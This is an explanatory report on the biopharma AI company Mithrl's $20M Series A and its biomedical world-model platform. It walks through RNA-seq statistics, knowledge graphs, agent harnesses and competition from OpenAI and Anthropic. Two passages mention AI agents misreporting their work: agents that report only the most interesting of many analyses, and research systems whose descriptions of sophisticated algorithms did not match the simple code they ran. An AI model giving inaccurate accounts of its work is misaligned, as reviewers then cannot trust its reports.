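# Mithrl's $20 million funding round and its biomedical world model

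## The company, the funding round and what it sells

Mithrl is a San Francisco company that sells artificial intelligence software to drugmakers. On September 15, 2026, it announced a $20 million Series A, which is usually a startup's first large round of investment after its seed round. Vivek Adarsh, the chief executive, told Axios about the round. In the Axios article, *Mithrl raises $20M Series A for biopharma AI infrastructure*, Breymeyer (2026) connected the round with how drug companies are broadening their AI spending from individual tools to systems that work across research and development.

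The venture capital firm Obvious Ventures led the round, and Headline, AGI House and several unnamed pharmaceutical executives also took part. These details come from reports by the trade outlets DevCuration and The SaaS News, which appear on *Mithrl*, the company's profile on the job site Simplify. According to DevCuration, the money will pay for product and engineering work, sales hiring, customer deployments and the rollout of Mithrl-1, the second generation of the company's platform. The SaaS News adds that Mithrl wants to use the technology more widely in cancer, diabetes, metabolic disease and cardiovascular disease. Mithrl has not published its valuation or the terms of the deal, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $20 million bought. The financing materials also do not include customers' names, security certifications or detailed methods for the benchmark results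 that Mithrl quotes.

Mithrl-1 centers on what the company calls its biomedical world model, a body of peer-reviewed findings, partners' datasets and customers' own data. AI models use it to answer research questions that arise in drug discovery and development. Many researchers use "world model" differently, to mean a model that predicts what an intervention will do.

### How a drug reaches trials, and where the data come from

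Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might act on. Chemists and biologists then look for a compound that acts on the target, and change its structure over many rounds until it is potent enough, reaches the right tissue and does not obviously harm cells. Preclinical testing in cells and animals comes next. To test the drug in people in the United States, a company files an Investigational New Drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration. The filing contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. If the agency raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may begin. Phase 1 trials mostly test safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing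 treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Discovery and preclinical testing take six years on average, according to Axios (2024). When it announced its seed round, Mithrl (2024) put the whole process, through US approval, at ten to fifteen years. Ganesh, the Obvious Ventures partner responsible for the Mithrl investment, acknowledged in the essay *Biological Awareness* (2026) that clinical trials are the slowest and most expensive stage. According to Fortune (2026), Fiona Marshall, the president of biomedical research at Novartis, suggested that AI might eventually take five years off discovery but that no algorithm lets a company skip safety trials in people. Mithrl works mostly on discovery and preclinical testing, the stages before the IND.

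Much of the evidence in that half is omics data, which are large-scale measurements of a sample's genes, RNA, proteins or metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use up). Sequencing machines produce the data on genes and RNA, and mass spectrometers produce most of the rest. A team looking for a target may compare diseased tissue with healthy tissue. Once it has a candidate compound, it may compare treated cells with untreated ones to learn what the compound does inside the cell (its mechanism of action). Researchers also use omics data in clinical trials, where they search blood or tumor samples for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of, for example, which patients are likely to respond.

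Mithrl started with RNA sequencing, which takes enough analysis that companies pay for help. A cell that uses a gene first copies it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene roughly indicates how active that gene is. The sequencing machine produces many millions of short fragments, called reads. An analyst discards the poor ones, matches the rest to genes, counts them, and tests whether each gene's count differs between two groups of samples by more than chance would explain. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag around 1,000 of them even if nothing had changed. The analyst has to correct for this.

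The final output is a list of genes, sometimes several hundred, that somebody still has to interpret. That person must work out which biological pathways the genes belong to, what other laboratories have published about them, and whether the result is worth another experiment. There are many ways to get this wrong. DevCuration points out, for example, that a rise in a gene's expression does not necessarily mean that its protein has become more active.

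### From RNA sequencing to Mithrl-1

Adarsh founded Mithrl in 2023 with Shara Balakrishnan, the chief technology officer. Both hold doctorates. Balakrishnan is a biologist, and Adarsh began his industry career at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Metacast's *How AI Is Doing Science with Vivek Adarsh, CEO of Mithrl* (2025). On November 14, 2024, they announced a $4 million seed round led by Bonfire Ventures, an early-stage investor in companies that sell to other businesses. The two announced rounds total $24 million.

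Mithrl's 2024 product had a fairly narrow purpose, which was to let biologists analyze their experiments themselves. Balakrishnan complained that the biologists who run experiments and the computational experts who analyze them often speak different languages. With the software, biologists could ask for an analysis in ordinary language, without writing code, and inspect the code and methods behind the result. Mithrl claimed that an analysis of RNA sequencing data that traditionally took about three months now took a few minutes, and that one person could do the work of a team of five experts, saving a company up to $100,000 a month. The announcement included no measurements to support these figures. Axios described the product as software-as-a-service, meaning that customers subscribe to it and use it online.

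Agents already did the work in the background. An agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using software tools. If a biologist wants to know what a compound does to liver cells, an agent might fetch the sequencing files, write and run code to compare treated and untreated cells, flag a sample that looks faulty, repeat the analysis without it, and search the literature on the genes whose activity changed.

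By 2025 Mithrl was using a more ambitious name for its product, the "AI Co-Scientist". In an interview for SynBioBeta's *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), Adarsh described a platform for omics data in general that analyzed a team's data, searched the literature and suggested what to do next. A Mithrl job advertisement called it the first such product on the market. Judging from these descriptions, the product had become broader. Customers still brought experimental data to be analyzed, but Mithrl now put more emphasis on interpreting it.

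That shift went further in 2026, when the product became the "Scientific Decision Engine". Mithrl used the phrase in the title of a poster for a meeting of laboratory service facilities early in the year and made it the brand on April 14. Adarsh (2026) wrote in *From Insight to Impact* that the change came because customers were asking new questions and finding things they could patent, as well as working faster. Adarsh also recalled the company's first promise as cutting months of analysis to weeks, but the 2024 announcement had promised minutes. In 2024 the company's long-term goal was to cut the time it takes to get a new drug approved to a few years. In April 2026 its goal was to get customers from idea to IND 50% faster, which would save about three years on the six-year average but would not shorten clinical trials.

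Mithrl's home page that spring, *The Scientific Decision Engine built for enterprise R&D*, advertised help with finding targets and biomarkers, comparing results with known biology, and working out mechanisms of action. In one application, Mithrl's software helped interpret results from Elephas, a company that tests therapies on tumor samples outside the body. The Pharma Letter's *One To Watch* called this Mithrl's first high-profile deployment in biopharma.

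For all of these jobs Mithrl relied on a knowledge graph, a database of entities, such as genes and diseases, linked by typed relations that can each include a source. For example, a graph could link the protein PCSK9 to the LDL receptor with the relation "promotes breakdown of", and link the receptor to LDL cholesterol with "removes from blood". Software that follows these links can propose that a drug that blocks PCSK9 will lower cholesterol, as several approved drugs do, and can show the papers that support each link. An ordinary text search would return the papers but leave the reader to connect the steps. The software's conclusion can be wrong if any link is wrong or holds only under certain conditions. A relation that holds in mouse liver may not hold in human muscle, and if the graph does not store such conditions, the software will connect the steps anyway.

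Mithrl-1, the product announced in September, also uses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are made by firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can keep using the frontier models they already prefer. Mithrl-1 runs inside the customer's own computing environment, where a harness (software that splits up tasks, chooses a model for each and checks the results) directs the models, and the biomedical world model provides them with the relevant biology. The company says every hypothesis comes with a confidence score, the supporting evidence and a record of the data, papers and analysis steps behind it, known as its provenance.

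The world model is probably a larger, renamed version of the "proprietary knowledge graph" that Adarsh credited for customers' discoveries in April. The September descriptions of the world model, with its curated research and its partner and customer data, are similar. The bigger change is in what Mithrl sells. In 2024 it sold an analysis that customers would otherwise have ordered from specialists. It now sells background knowledge and record-keeping for AI models that other companies build and that its customers can also buy directly.

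### When Obvious invested, and when the product came out

Obvious Ventures' only documented investment in Mithrl is the Series A of September 15, 2026. *Rohan Ganesh*, an undated profile on the firm's website, includes Mithrl among the companies in which Ganesh "has led investments" but does not name a round. The funding tracker VCBacked's undated entry, *Mithrl*, lists only the seed round and Bonfire. Neither source establishes whether Obvious Ventures invested earlier. Mithrl has not confirmed how much it has raised in total, so an earlier private investment is possible, but there is no evidence of one in the public record.

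On June 8, Ganesh published an essay making the case for Mithrl, which praised its product and named Johnson & Johnson and Roche among its partners. The essay does not mention any investment by Obvious in Mithrl, but Obvious led the round that Mithrl announced three months later, so the essay is still an investor's view of the company.

Accounts of the product's release differ by a few days. DevCuration wrote on September 16 that Mithrl-1 was available for early access and that the world model would launch in the week after the funding announcement. Simplify's summary of the company dates early access to Mithrl-1 from September 21, the Monday of that week. DevCuration's account is the better one to follow because it was written at the time and distinguishes the Mithrl-1 platform from the world model. Simplify may well have given the world model's launch date to the platform. Some customers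 probably had a version of the world model already. The SaaS News based its report on an item in *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* whose headline says Mithrl raised the money to "expand deployment" of the world model, which implies that deployment had begun.

### Three views of what drugmakers need

People disagree about whether drugmakers need this kind of product. Mithrl and its investors say drugmakers need a separate evidence layer, which is software between general AI models and a company's data that supplies sourced biological knowledge and records what each answer is based on. The opposing commercial view is that general models will be enough if they have connectors, which let them read databases and run tools. This view has gained force since OpenAI released a life sciences model (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026) and Anthropic launched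 Claude Science, which LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes as a sign of where the field is heading. A third view is that stored evidence is not a world model at all, because a world model must predict what an intervention will do. The Zitnik Lab at Harvard defines biomedical world models as systems that "simulate how biological systems evolve under interventions", and the Paris startup Rivercell has raised $25 million to build one for the cell (Dina, *Rivercell raises $25M seed to build an AI world model*, 2026).

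## The view that drugmakers need a separate evidence layer

The case for Mithrl's product depends partly on a prediction Ganesh made in the June essay, which argued that no single foundation model (a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks) will dominate drug discovery. One model may be best at reading papers and another at predicting how a molecule behaves in the body. If so, a company does better by sending each task to the best model for it, along with the right background, than by using one model for everything. Ganesh calls this orchestration. Ganesh also expects that none of the twenty largest drug companies will be built around AI within five years, which would leave room for an outside supplier to do this for them.

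Ganesh's best evidence comes from narrow prediction tasks. Inductive Bio, a startup, predicts how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a small molecule, and whether the molecule is toxic. It came first among more than 370 entries in a blind competition, ahead of teams from Merck and the chipmaker Nvidia. Ganesh attributes the win to data that a group of biotech companies pooled, which cover a wider range of molecules than any one drug company's archive. A second startup, Synteny, designs T-cell receptors, the proteins some immune cells use to recognize their targets. It says it has about 1,000 times as many examples of successful binding as all public sources combined. Ganesh also mentions a counterexample, the model Evo, but considers such cases exceptions. Evo's developers trained it on 2.7 million genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them, and it can predict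 the effects of mutations without special training for that task.

The competition result is fairly strong evidence that a small team with the right data can beat much larger ones at predicting a molecule's properties, because the entrants could not see the answers. But Mithrl mostly sells other work, such as analyzing experiments and interpreting the results, and a win in chemistry does not show that several frontier models would do that work better than the best one alone. Investors outside biology are still backing a similar idea. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) describes a company that sends each query to whichever model suits it at the best price, and links the investment to a wider expectation that businesses will not rely on a single model.

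The other half of the argument is that models need context, which would be true even if one model became the best at everything. If a laboratory accidentally swaps two samples, even the most capable model can't learn this from published papers and needs the laboratory's own records. Adarsh similarly complained in April that scientists work with fragmented data and analyses that nobody can reproduce. According to Breymeyer, Mithrl is betting that drugmakers need infrastructure that works across the scientific systems and data they already have. DevCuration, whose report Simplify reproduces, argued that access to models is becoming less scarce than validated context, meaning a record of what somebody measured, what somebody inferred, and how much confidence each answer deserves.

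Context matters more when agents work through many steps without a person checking each one. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, warned that a small error by an agent can affect the tools it uses next, the evidence it relies on and the decisions that follow. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step analysis right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated, all ten steps will be right only about 82% of the time. If a check catches and fixes half of the errors at each step, the figure rises to about 90%. An evidence layer is supposed to supply such checks and the information they require.

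### Connecting the system to a company's data

Mithrl has published only part of the design. Much of the public detail comes from its job advertisements, several of which date from when it called the product an AI Co-Scientist. They are good evidence of what Mithrl wanted its engineers to build, but weaker evidence of what customers have today. For the remaining steps, industry practice and a few published systems show how such software usually works.

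In a hypothetical example, a drug company has a compound, X-12, that it hopes will lower cholesterol. Its biologists add X-12 to six dishes of human liver cells, and add only the solvent used to dissolve it to six more. After 24 hours, they sequence the RNA from all twelve dishes and ask the system what X-12 did to the cells.

Engineers have to install the system before anyone can ask that question. According to Mithrl's *Forward Deployed Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement for staff who set up the software with customers, the platform runs in the customer's private cloud on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Mithrl's engineers work with the customer's security staff to configure the network and data access rules, then run tests, including scientific ones, before researchers begin. The sequencing files can therefore stay on systems the customer controls.

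The text of a question may still leave a private installation. Frontier models usually run on computers belonging to their developers or to a cloud provider, and to get an answer the harness has to send the model some text, which might include the structure of X-12. Companies commonly handle this by using a copy of the model that their cloud provider hosts under their own account, or by signing a contract that forbids the model's developer from keeping the text. Mithrl's advertisement does not cover where the text goes.

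The advertisement mentions access permissions only in general terms, so the details here come from common practice. Suppose a second team at the same company is working on diabetes with a partner's data, under a contract that lets the company use the data only for diabetes. The company can easily lock the partner's files, but if the system has already turned them into findings and stored those in a shared knowledge graph, the X-12 team might receive one in an answer without ever opening a file. To prevent this, the permission has to stay attached to everything the system derives from the data, including summaries and saved answers. The agents also have to search with the permissions of the person who asked, because an agent with an administrator's access can read data that the person isn't allowed to see.

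A related worry is that one customer's data could leak to another. DevCuration points out that Mithrl has to preserve what belongs to one research program while keeping the platform reusable. Mithrl can safely reuse its code and the public findings it has curated, but using one customer's unpublished results for another would be a serious breach. Separate installations for each customer make this less likely, although neither DevCuration's report nor the job advertisement states which material Mithrl carries from one customer to the next.

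The system then needs the data. Mithrl's engineers build connections that let customers' systems send data to the platform or start a task on it. The advertisement does not name any laboratory instruments or record-keeping products, so this part of the example comes from common practice. A sequencing machine writes large files of reads, and a sample-tracking system records which tube came from which dish. The dose is often in an electronic notebook, where a biologist typed it as free text. The software has to join all three, usually by sample number. If the notebook has "S-07" and the sequencing file has "S07", the join may fail and leave a good RNA measurement with no dose attached, which is a common way for companies to lose experimental conditions.

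The software checks the reads before using them. Mithrl advertised for a lead engineer to build pipelines (fixed series of processing steps that anyone can rerun) with separate quality checks for each type of data, from microarrays to images. For RNA, the usual checks include how many reads each sample produced and what share of them match the human genome. These checks easily find damaged samples but may miss an undamaged sample with the wrong label.

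If somebody swaps the labels on one treated dish and one untreated dish, each group of six contains one dish that belongs in the other. The average difference between the groups shrinks to two thirds of its true size, and the spread within each group grows, so the analysis will miss many real effects. Software can often detect the swap, because the RNA from the supposedly untreated dish looks like RNA from treated cells. In an interview on the Mendelspod podcast, Adarsh said that Mithrl's software had saved a user from a costly error by catching a mislabeled sample. But cells sometimes respond unusually to a drug, and an agent that removes every odd sample will make the results look cleaner than they are. Somebody should check the laboratory records before the agent deletes or relabels anything.

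The last part of the preparation is matching names, units and descriptions. Mithrl describes this step in *Data Scientist, Knowledge Graphs*, a job advertisement for someone to bring public datasets into a common format. Biologists write the same gene in different ways. The gene for the tumor-suppressing protein p53, for example, is *TP53* in humans and *Trp53* in mice. Doses are also recorded in different units. For a compound with a molecular weight of 500, 0.5 micrograms per milliliter is the same as 1 micromolar, but a program that reads "1 micromolar" as "1 nanomolar" will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Descriptions of samples are even harder to match. "Control" may mean cells that received nothing or cells that received only the solvent. "Liver cells" may mean cells from a donor or HepG2, a laboratory line derived from a liver tumor that behaves differently in many ways. If the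 software gives different kinds of sample the same label, the data become easier to search, but the reader can no longer see a difference that might explain the result.

### From 20,000 genes to a pathway

Once the twelve samples are ready, an agent can compare the two groups gene by gene. Another Mithrl job advertisement, *ML Engineer, Biological Analysis & Simulation*, describes a standard set of analyses for every dataset, including tests for differences in gene activity and for affected pathways. It does not specify which statistical corrections the software uses, so the methods below are the usual ones.

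For each gene, the software calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if X-12 had no effect on that gene. If 1,900 genes have p-values below 5%, something has probably changed, since chance alone would account for only about 1,000. But around half of the list may be false alarms, and the list alone doesn't show which ones.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A gene passes only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.0000025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole experiment to 5% or less. But with only six dishes in each group, it will also reject many genes that X-12 affects.

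Most analysts of RNA data therefore accept a few false alarms and control their share of the list instead. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the genes from the smallest p-value to the largest. It then finds the largest rank k for which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k / 20,000) × 0.05

and keeps every gene up to that rank. Suppose the last gene to meet this condition is number 400, with a p-value of 0.0009. Its limit is (400 / 20,000) × 0.05 = 0.001, so it passes. If X-12 did nothing, chance would put about 20,000 × 0.0009 = 18 genes at or below that p-value, and 18 is 4.5% of 400. The team now has a list of 400 genes and can expect roughly 5% of them, or fewer, to be false alarms.

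The correction accounts only for chance. If a technician processed all the treated dishes on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday, measurements for some genes will differ because of the day, and those differences will easily pass the test. The system therefore has to keep the processing date along with the other conditions.

Agents can also produce false findings by running many analyses on the same data. Mithrl's advertisement for the machine-learning engineer describes a system that runs dozens of analyses on each dataset and combines them into a coherent scientific narrative. If an agent runs 30 independent tests on data with no real effects, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If the agent then reports only the most interesting result, the biologist won't know about the other 29 tests. Human analysts do this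 too, sometimes without noticing, but an agent can try many more analyses in an afternoon. The system should count every analysis it runs and correct for all of them, or test the finding again in new cells.

A list of 400 genes is still hard to interpret, so the next step is to look for pathways. Suppose a public database lists 100 genes that help cells manage their cholesterol, and 12 of them are among the 400. The 400 are 2% of all 20,000 genes, so a random draw of that size would include about two of the 100. It would include 12 or more about once in a million tries.

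That figure overstates the evidence. Liver cells do not use every gene. If they use only 12,000, and these include the whole cholesterol set, more than three of the set would be expected on the list by chance, instead of two. Genes in a pathway also tend to rise and fall together, so the 12 changes may be a single event counted 12 times. And since databases contain thousands of pathways, the analyst has to correct for multiple testing again. The cholesterol result would probably hold up after these adjustments. It would support the modest conclusion that X-12 has disturbed the way these cells handle cholesterol, but would not show in which direction.

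### What one stored finding has to hold

To go further, the system has to connect the experiment with other scientists' findings, a step that Mithrl advertised on its home page. Its advertisement for the knowledge-graph data scientist names some of the sources, including GTEx, which measures gene activity in many healthy human tissues; TCGA, which catalogs molecular changes in tumors; and Open Targets, which collects evidence connecting genes with diseases. Anyone can consult these resources, so whatever advantage Mithrl has must come from its partners' data and from selecting, matching and updating the data. Mithrl's *Data Engineer, Knowledge Graphs* describes the interfaces that the company's AI uses to query the graph.

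The quality of the answer depends on how much detail the graph stores about each finding. Mithrl advertised for a data scientist to define the types of entity and relation, and rules for the accompanying details, but the advertisement does not list the fields. The table uses one result from the X-12 experiment to show what a useful record would need. The gene in that result, *HMGCR*, carries the instructions for an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol.

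| Part of the record | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Compound X-12 and the human gene *HMGCR*, each with a database number | The software attaches the result to another gene with a similar name |
| Relation | "Raises the amount of RNA from" | A vaguer word, such as "activates", turns an RNA result into a claim about the enzyme |
| Cell type | Liver cells from a human donor | A result from tumor cells passes for one from healthy liver |
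| Dose and time | 1 micromolar for 24 hours | A side effect of a toxic dose looks like the drug's normal action |
| Method | RNA sequencing, six dishes against six | The reader cannot judge how strong the evidence is |
| Size of effect | 1.8 times as much RNA, corrected p-value 0.01 | A tiny change counts as much as a large one |
| Source | Experiment number, data file and version of the analysis | Nobody can check the finding, or withdraw it if it is wrong |
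| Status | Measured | A guess counts as evidence |

The status field is easy to neglect. Suppose the graph contains the measured finding that X-12 raises *HMGCR* RNA and the well-established fact that the enzyme from this gene helps to make cholesterol. Software can combine the two and propose that X-12 raises cholesterol production, which nobody has measured. The graph can store this reasonable hypothesis if the status field labels it "inferred" and the entry links to the two findings behind it.

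If the label disappears, the inference can end up counted as evidence for itself. Another agent, working on a different question, finds "X-12 raises cholesterol production" in the graph and cites it as evidence. A third agent then finds two records that agree and gives the claim more weight, although both records come from the same twelve dishes. This is a realistic risk for Mithrl's design, because the advertisement for the data scientist describes a feature that lets customers build their own knowledge graphs from analyses they run on the platform. It also lists link prediction, a technique that guesses missing relations from the pattern of known ones, as a desirable skill. Both are useful, but they add inferences to a store that users may take for a list of facts. DevCuration warned that an inferred relationship is not equivalent to an observed one, and that fluent scientific language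 can hide the loss of the conditions that made a finding defensible.

One risk in using published findings is that language models sometimes invent references when they write from memory. Google Research's *Science One Framework*, a system for automated research, avoids this by looking up every reference in a database. In Google's own comparison of five systems, all of its references were real, while the worst of the others invented up to 21% of theirs. Mithrl's use of stored sources should give similar protection.

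A search can return a real paper that does not match the experiment. For example, a search for *HMGCR* and cholesterol may return a study of mice on a high-fat diet, or of a different drug at a hundred times the dose. Checking that the paper exists will not reveal the mismatch, so the software also has to compare the paper's cell type, dose and method with those in the experiment. It can do this only if the graph has kept those details. A good search should also look for papers that contradict the hypothesis, because an agent that searches for support will usually find some.

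### Why more RNA does not prove more protein activity

In the example, the inference that X-12 raises cholesterol production may be backwards. Statins, the most widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs, block the enzyme that *HMGCR* encodes. When a liver cell runs short of cholesterol, it turns up the genes for making it, including *HMGCR*. So in cells treated with a statin, *HMGCR* RNA rises even though the enzyme is doing less work. If X-12 acts the same way, the RNA results that seem to count against it are a sign that it is working as the company hoped.

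RNA levels may not match protein activity for other reasons too. The cell may translate the RNA into protein slowly, or break the protein down as fast as it makes it. Chemical changes, such as the addition of a phosphate group, also switch many proteins on or off, and RNA sequencing does not detect them. To find out what X-12 does, the biologists could measure the amount of the enzyme by mass spectrometry and then test how well it works. More directly, they could feed the cells a labeled ingredient of cholesterol and measure how much of the label ends up in new cholesterol.

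On its home page, Mithrl advertised that its earlier product could trace mechanisms "from gene expression to pathway dysregulation". The statin case shows how much evidence that step requires and where an evidence layer is most useful. If the graph records both that statins block the enzyme and that they raise its RNA, the system can detect that X-12 produces a similar RNA pattern, give the biologists both explanations, and suggest the cholesterol measurement that would distinguish them. A graph that had reduced the same papers to "statins affect *HMGCR*" would not help.

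A capable frontier model may well provide accurate information about statins without any graph. But if the relevant comparison were an unpublished experiment that the same company ran four years earlier on a compound it then abandoned, only software with access to the company's records could find it. This kind of case supports Mithrl's view most clearly, although the valuable part is then the customer's own data rather than Mithrl's curated literature.

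### Dividing the work among agents and models

According to Ganesh, Mithrl's harness runs more than 150 sub-agents, each handling a limited task within a larger process. The sub-agents use frontier models, open-source models and customers' own models, and the harness continually evaluates which model suits which task. DevCuration adds that customers can build and manage their own agents. Neither source explains how the harness divides up a question or chooses between models.

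Published systems show how the division may work. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, which its developers also described in *Science*, is an open-source system in which an agent acting as chief scientific officer first clarifies the question with the user. This agent then assigns parts of the work to specialist agents, such as those for genetics or clinical trials, and combines their findings. A reviewing agent checks the methods and claims, and asks for more analysis if the evidence is incomplete. The Stanford researchers used the system to relate features of drug targets to the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials, and they note that its analyses produce hypotheses that still need testing. *The scientific harness, opened up*, from Causaly, another company that sells AI to drug researchers, describes a broadly similar arrangement in which a failed evaluation sends work back to an earlier stage.

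For X-12, a coordinating agent might give the gene comparison to one sub-agent, the search for papers to a second and the chemistry to a third. The chemistry agent might use a specialized program to estimate how well X-12 fits into the enzyme that statins block. Mithrl's advertisement for the machine-learning engineer lists such programs among the tools the new employee would connect. A reviewer would then check whether the papers concern liver cells and whether anyone has measured the protein.

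Engineers usually choose a model for each task, a process known as routing, by testing the models on questions with known answers. They record each model's accuracy and cost on each type of question, then send later questions of that type to the cheapest model that is accurate enough. They repeat the tests when a developer releases a new version of a model. Routing can save money and improve answers, and Mithrl reports a large reduction in the text its models process. Routing fails when the test questions differ from the real ones. A cheap model that did well on questions about famous cancer genes may do badly on an obscure liver enzyme, and the harness will keep using it because its test score is good.

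Using many agents does not guarantee independent checks either. If the agents that interpret the RNA data and review the interpretation use the same frontier model, both may infer that more *HMGCR* RNA means more cholesterol. Using a different model for the review should help somewhat, as would a fixed rule against drawing conclusions about protein activity from RNA alone. Mithrl's figure of 150 sub-agents gives some idea of how finely it divides the work, but little indication of how often these checks succeed.

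### The confidence score and the audit record

The biologists receive an answer with its evidence and a confidence score. Mithrl has not made public how it calculates the score, and several different methods are in common use. A model can generate an estimate of its own confidence. The software can also run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or it can add up the evidence and give more weight to better studies. These methods may produce very different scores. For example, a model that misreads RNA data in the same way every time would get a perfect score for agreement despite the error.

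A score is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the hypotheses scored 0.8 turn out to be right. To check this, a company has to test a fair sample of those hypotheses in the laboratory. If it confirms 55 out of 100, biologists should read 0.8 as closer to 0.55. Good calibration data are scarce because the experiments take months and scientists mostly follow up the hypotheses they already like. Mithrl's published score of 0.96 for scientific correctness is an average rating by experts in a benchmark, so biologists should not read it as the probability that any particular answer is right.

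One score for a whole hypothesis can also hide its weakest part. In the example, the system can assign near certainty to the rise in *HMGCR* RNA and fairly high confidence to the cholesterol pathway's involvement, but it has little basis for saying whether cholesterol production rose or fell. A biologist deciding what to test next needs a separate judgment on each of these three claims.

The last step is the audit record, which Mithrl has described in part. Its knowledge-graph team was to build version histories, change tracking and provenance for all data and relations, and Adarsh promised customers the AI's "complete chain-of-thought reasoning", the text in which a model works through a problem. That text helps a reviewer, but it is an imperfect record of what happened, because a model can reach an answer one way and describe another. The *Science One Framework* comparison found a similar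 mismatch in research software. Some of the competing systems described sophisticated algorithms, but the code they submitted followed a simple fixed rule. A reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed this, so the record has to include the code that ran.

For X-12, a complete record would contain the original files, the sample labels and any corrections to them, the code, the papers the agents retrieved, and the versions of the graph and the models. It would also need the analyses with no findings, since a reader cannot judge the multiple-testing problem without them. Frontier models may word an answer differently each time, and their developers eventually withdraw old versions. Another analyst should therefore be able to rerun the statistical steps without any model and get the same 400 genes from the same twelve samples.

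Suppose a technician discovers six months later that two of the twelve dishes had the wrong labels. With a good record, the company can find every answer that used data from those dishes, every inference the agents stored in the graph as a result, and every later experiment the team based on them. It can then repeat the analysis with the right labels. Without one, it can correct the original file, but the old conclusion will stay in the graph for the next agent to find.

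## The view that general AI models with connectors are enough

A drug company could now build much of the system in the X-12 example without Mithrl. It would need a frontier model, somewhere to run the model's code, and connectors to the relevant databases and laboratory systems. OpenAI and Anthropic offer all of these to drugmakers. A company that buys a separate evidence layer may be paying for something that its model supplier will soon include or that its own engineers could build.

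A connector is a small program that gives a model a list of operations, such as "find an experiment by its number", and the inputs each one needs. The model writes a short structured request, which the connector passes to the database, and the connector returns the result to the model as text. Most large public databases in biology already accept queries from programs, so a connector to one of them takes little work to build. Connectors to internal systems take longer because of access permissions and old file formats.

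Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Without a shared standard, a company that uses 3 models and 20 data systems might need 3 × 20 = 60 separate links. With one, each model and data system needs only its own adapter, 23 in all, and a fourth model requires one more adapter instead of 20 more links. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*, by October 2025 Anthropic had connected its model Claude to PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and to Benchling, whose electronic notebooks many biotech companies use. A biologist might well have recorded the dose of X-12 in Benchling.

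Better models also make some of a vendor's work unnecessary. A vendor might write a rule that stops a model from treating more RNA as proof of more protein activity, and next year's model may not need the rule. MedCity News (2026) describes Anthropic as betting that science will follow programming, where AI went from completing lines of code to working with growing independence. There is some laboratory evidence for this. Anthropic reported in *Claude accelerates protein design* that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. Until recently, specialized models did this work.

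### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. It is meant for multi-step tasks such as weighing published evidence, proposing hypotheses and planning experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers.

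OpenAI restricts access to the model to guard against biological misuse. At launch, only business customers in the United States that passed a review could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI later opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide, and ended the research preview on September 11, four days before Mithrl announced its funding.

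The free software that OpenAI released with the model is probably a bigger threat to Mithrl than the model itself. It is a plugin that links Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, on subjects including human genetics, protein structure and clinical evidence. The plugin works with OpenAI's ordinary models, so a scientist can use it without passing the review. Mithrl would find it hard to charge much for access to the same kind of public data.

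A second plugin comes close to Mithrl's original product. The user supplies a list of samples, the raw RNA reads and some reference files. The plugin checks the inputs, estimates how much RNA came from each gene, and returns the counts with a quality report, a provenance record and a list of caveats. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* presents the two plugins as a way to connect outside evidence with a company's own omics data. For X-12, they would cover the early steps of the analysis and the search for related findings. OpenAI has since combined such tools in Rosalind Workbench, a research preview described in OpenAI's *Rosalind*. Users approve the plan before the analysis runs, and can compare the result with published papers to see where the evidence agrees and what is missing.

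It is less clear how much a specialized model adds. The updated GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6% on GeneBench, OpenAI's own test of long genomics analyses, against 20.4% for the general model GPT-5.5. This small gap suggests drugmakers can do nearly as well with a general model, although both models failed most of the tasks.

A test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics went better. It used unpublished RNA sequences, so the answers could not have been available to the model, and compared the results with 57 past scores from human experts. GPT-Rosalind's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts in predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th in designing new ones. Taking the best of ten makes the model look more useful than it would be in practice, because a company that does not yet know the answer cannot tell which of the ten to trust.

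Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, uses GPT-Rosalind too. Mishal Patel, who leads AI for its research and development, said that advanced models must be "grounded in trusted scientific data" and connected to validated tools. That argument would also support Mithrl's sales pitch, but Patel gave it as a reason to work with OpenAI.

### Claude Science

On September 16, the day after Mithrl's announcement, Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that Novo Nordisk would also use Anthropic's Claude Science directly. A large drugmaker can evidently buy from two AI laboratories at once, which gives it some of the choice between models that Mithrl advertises.

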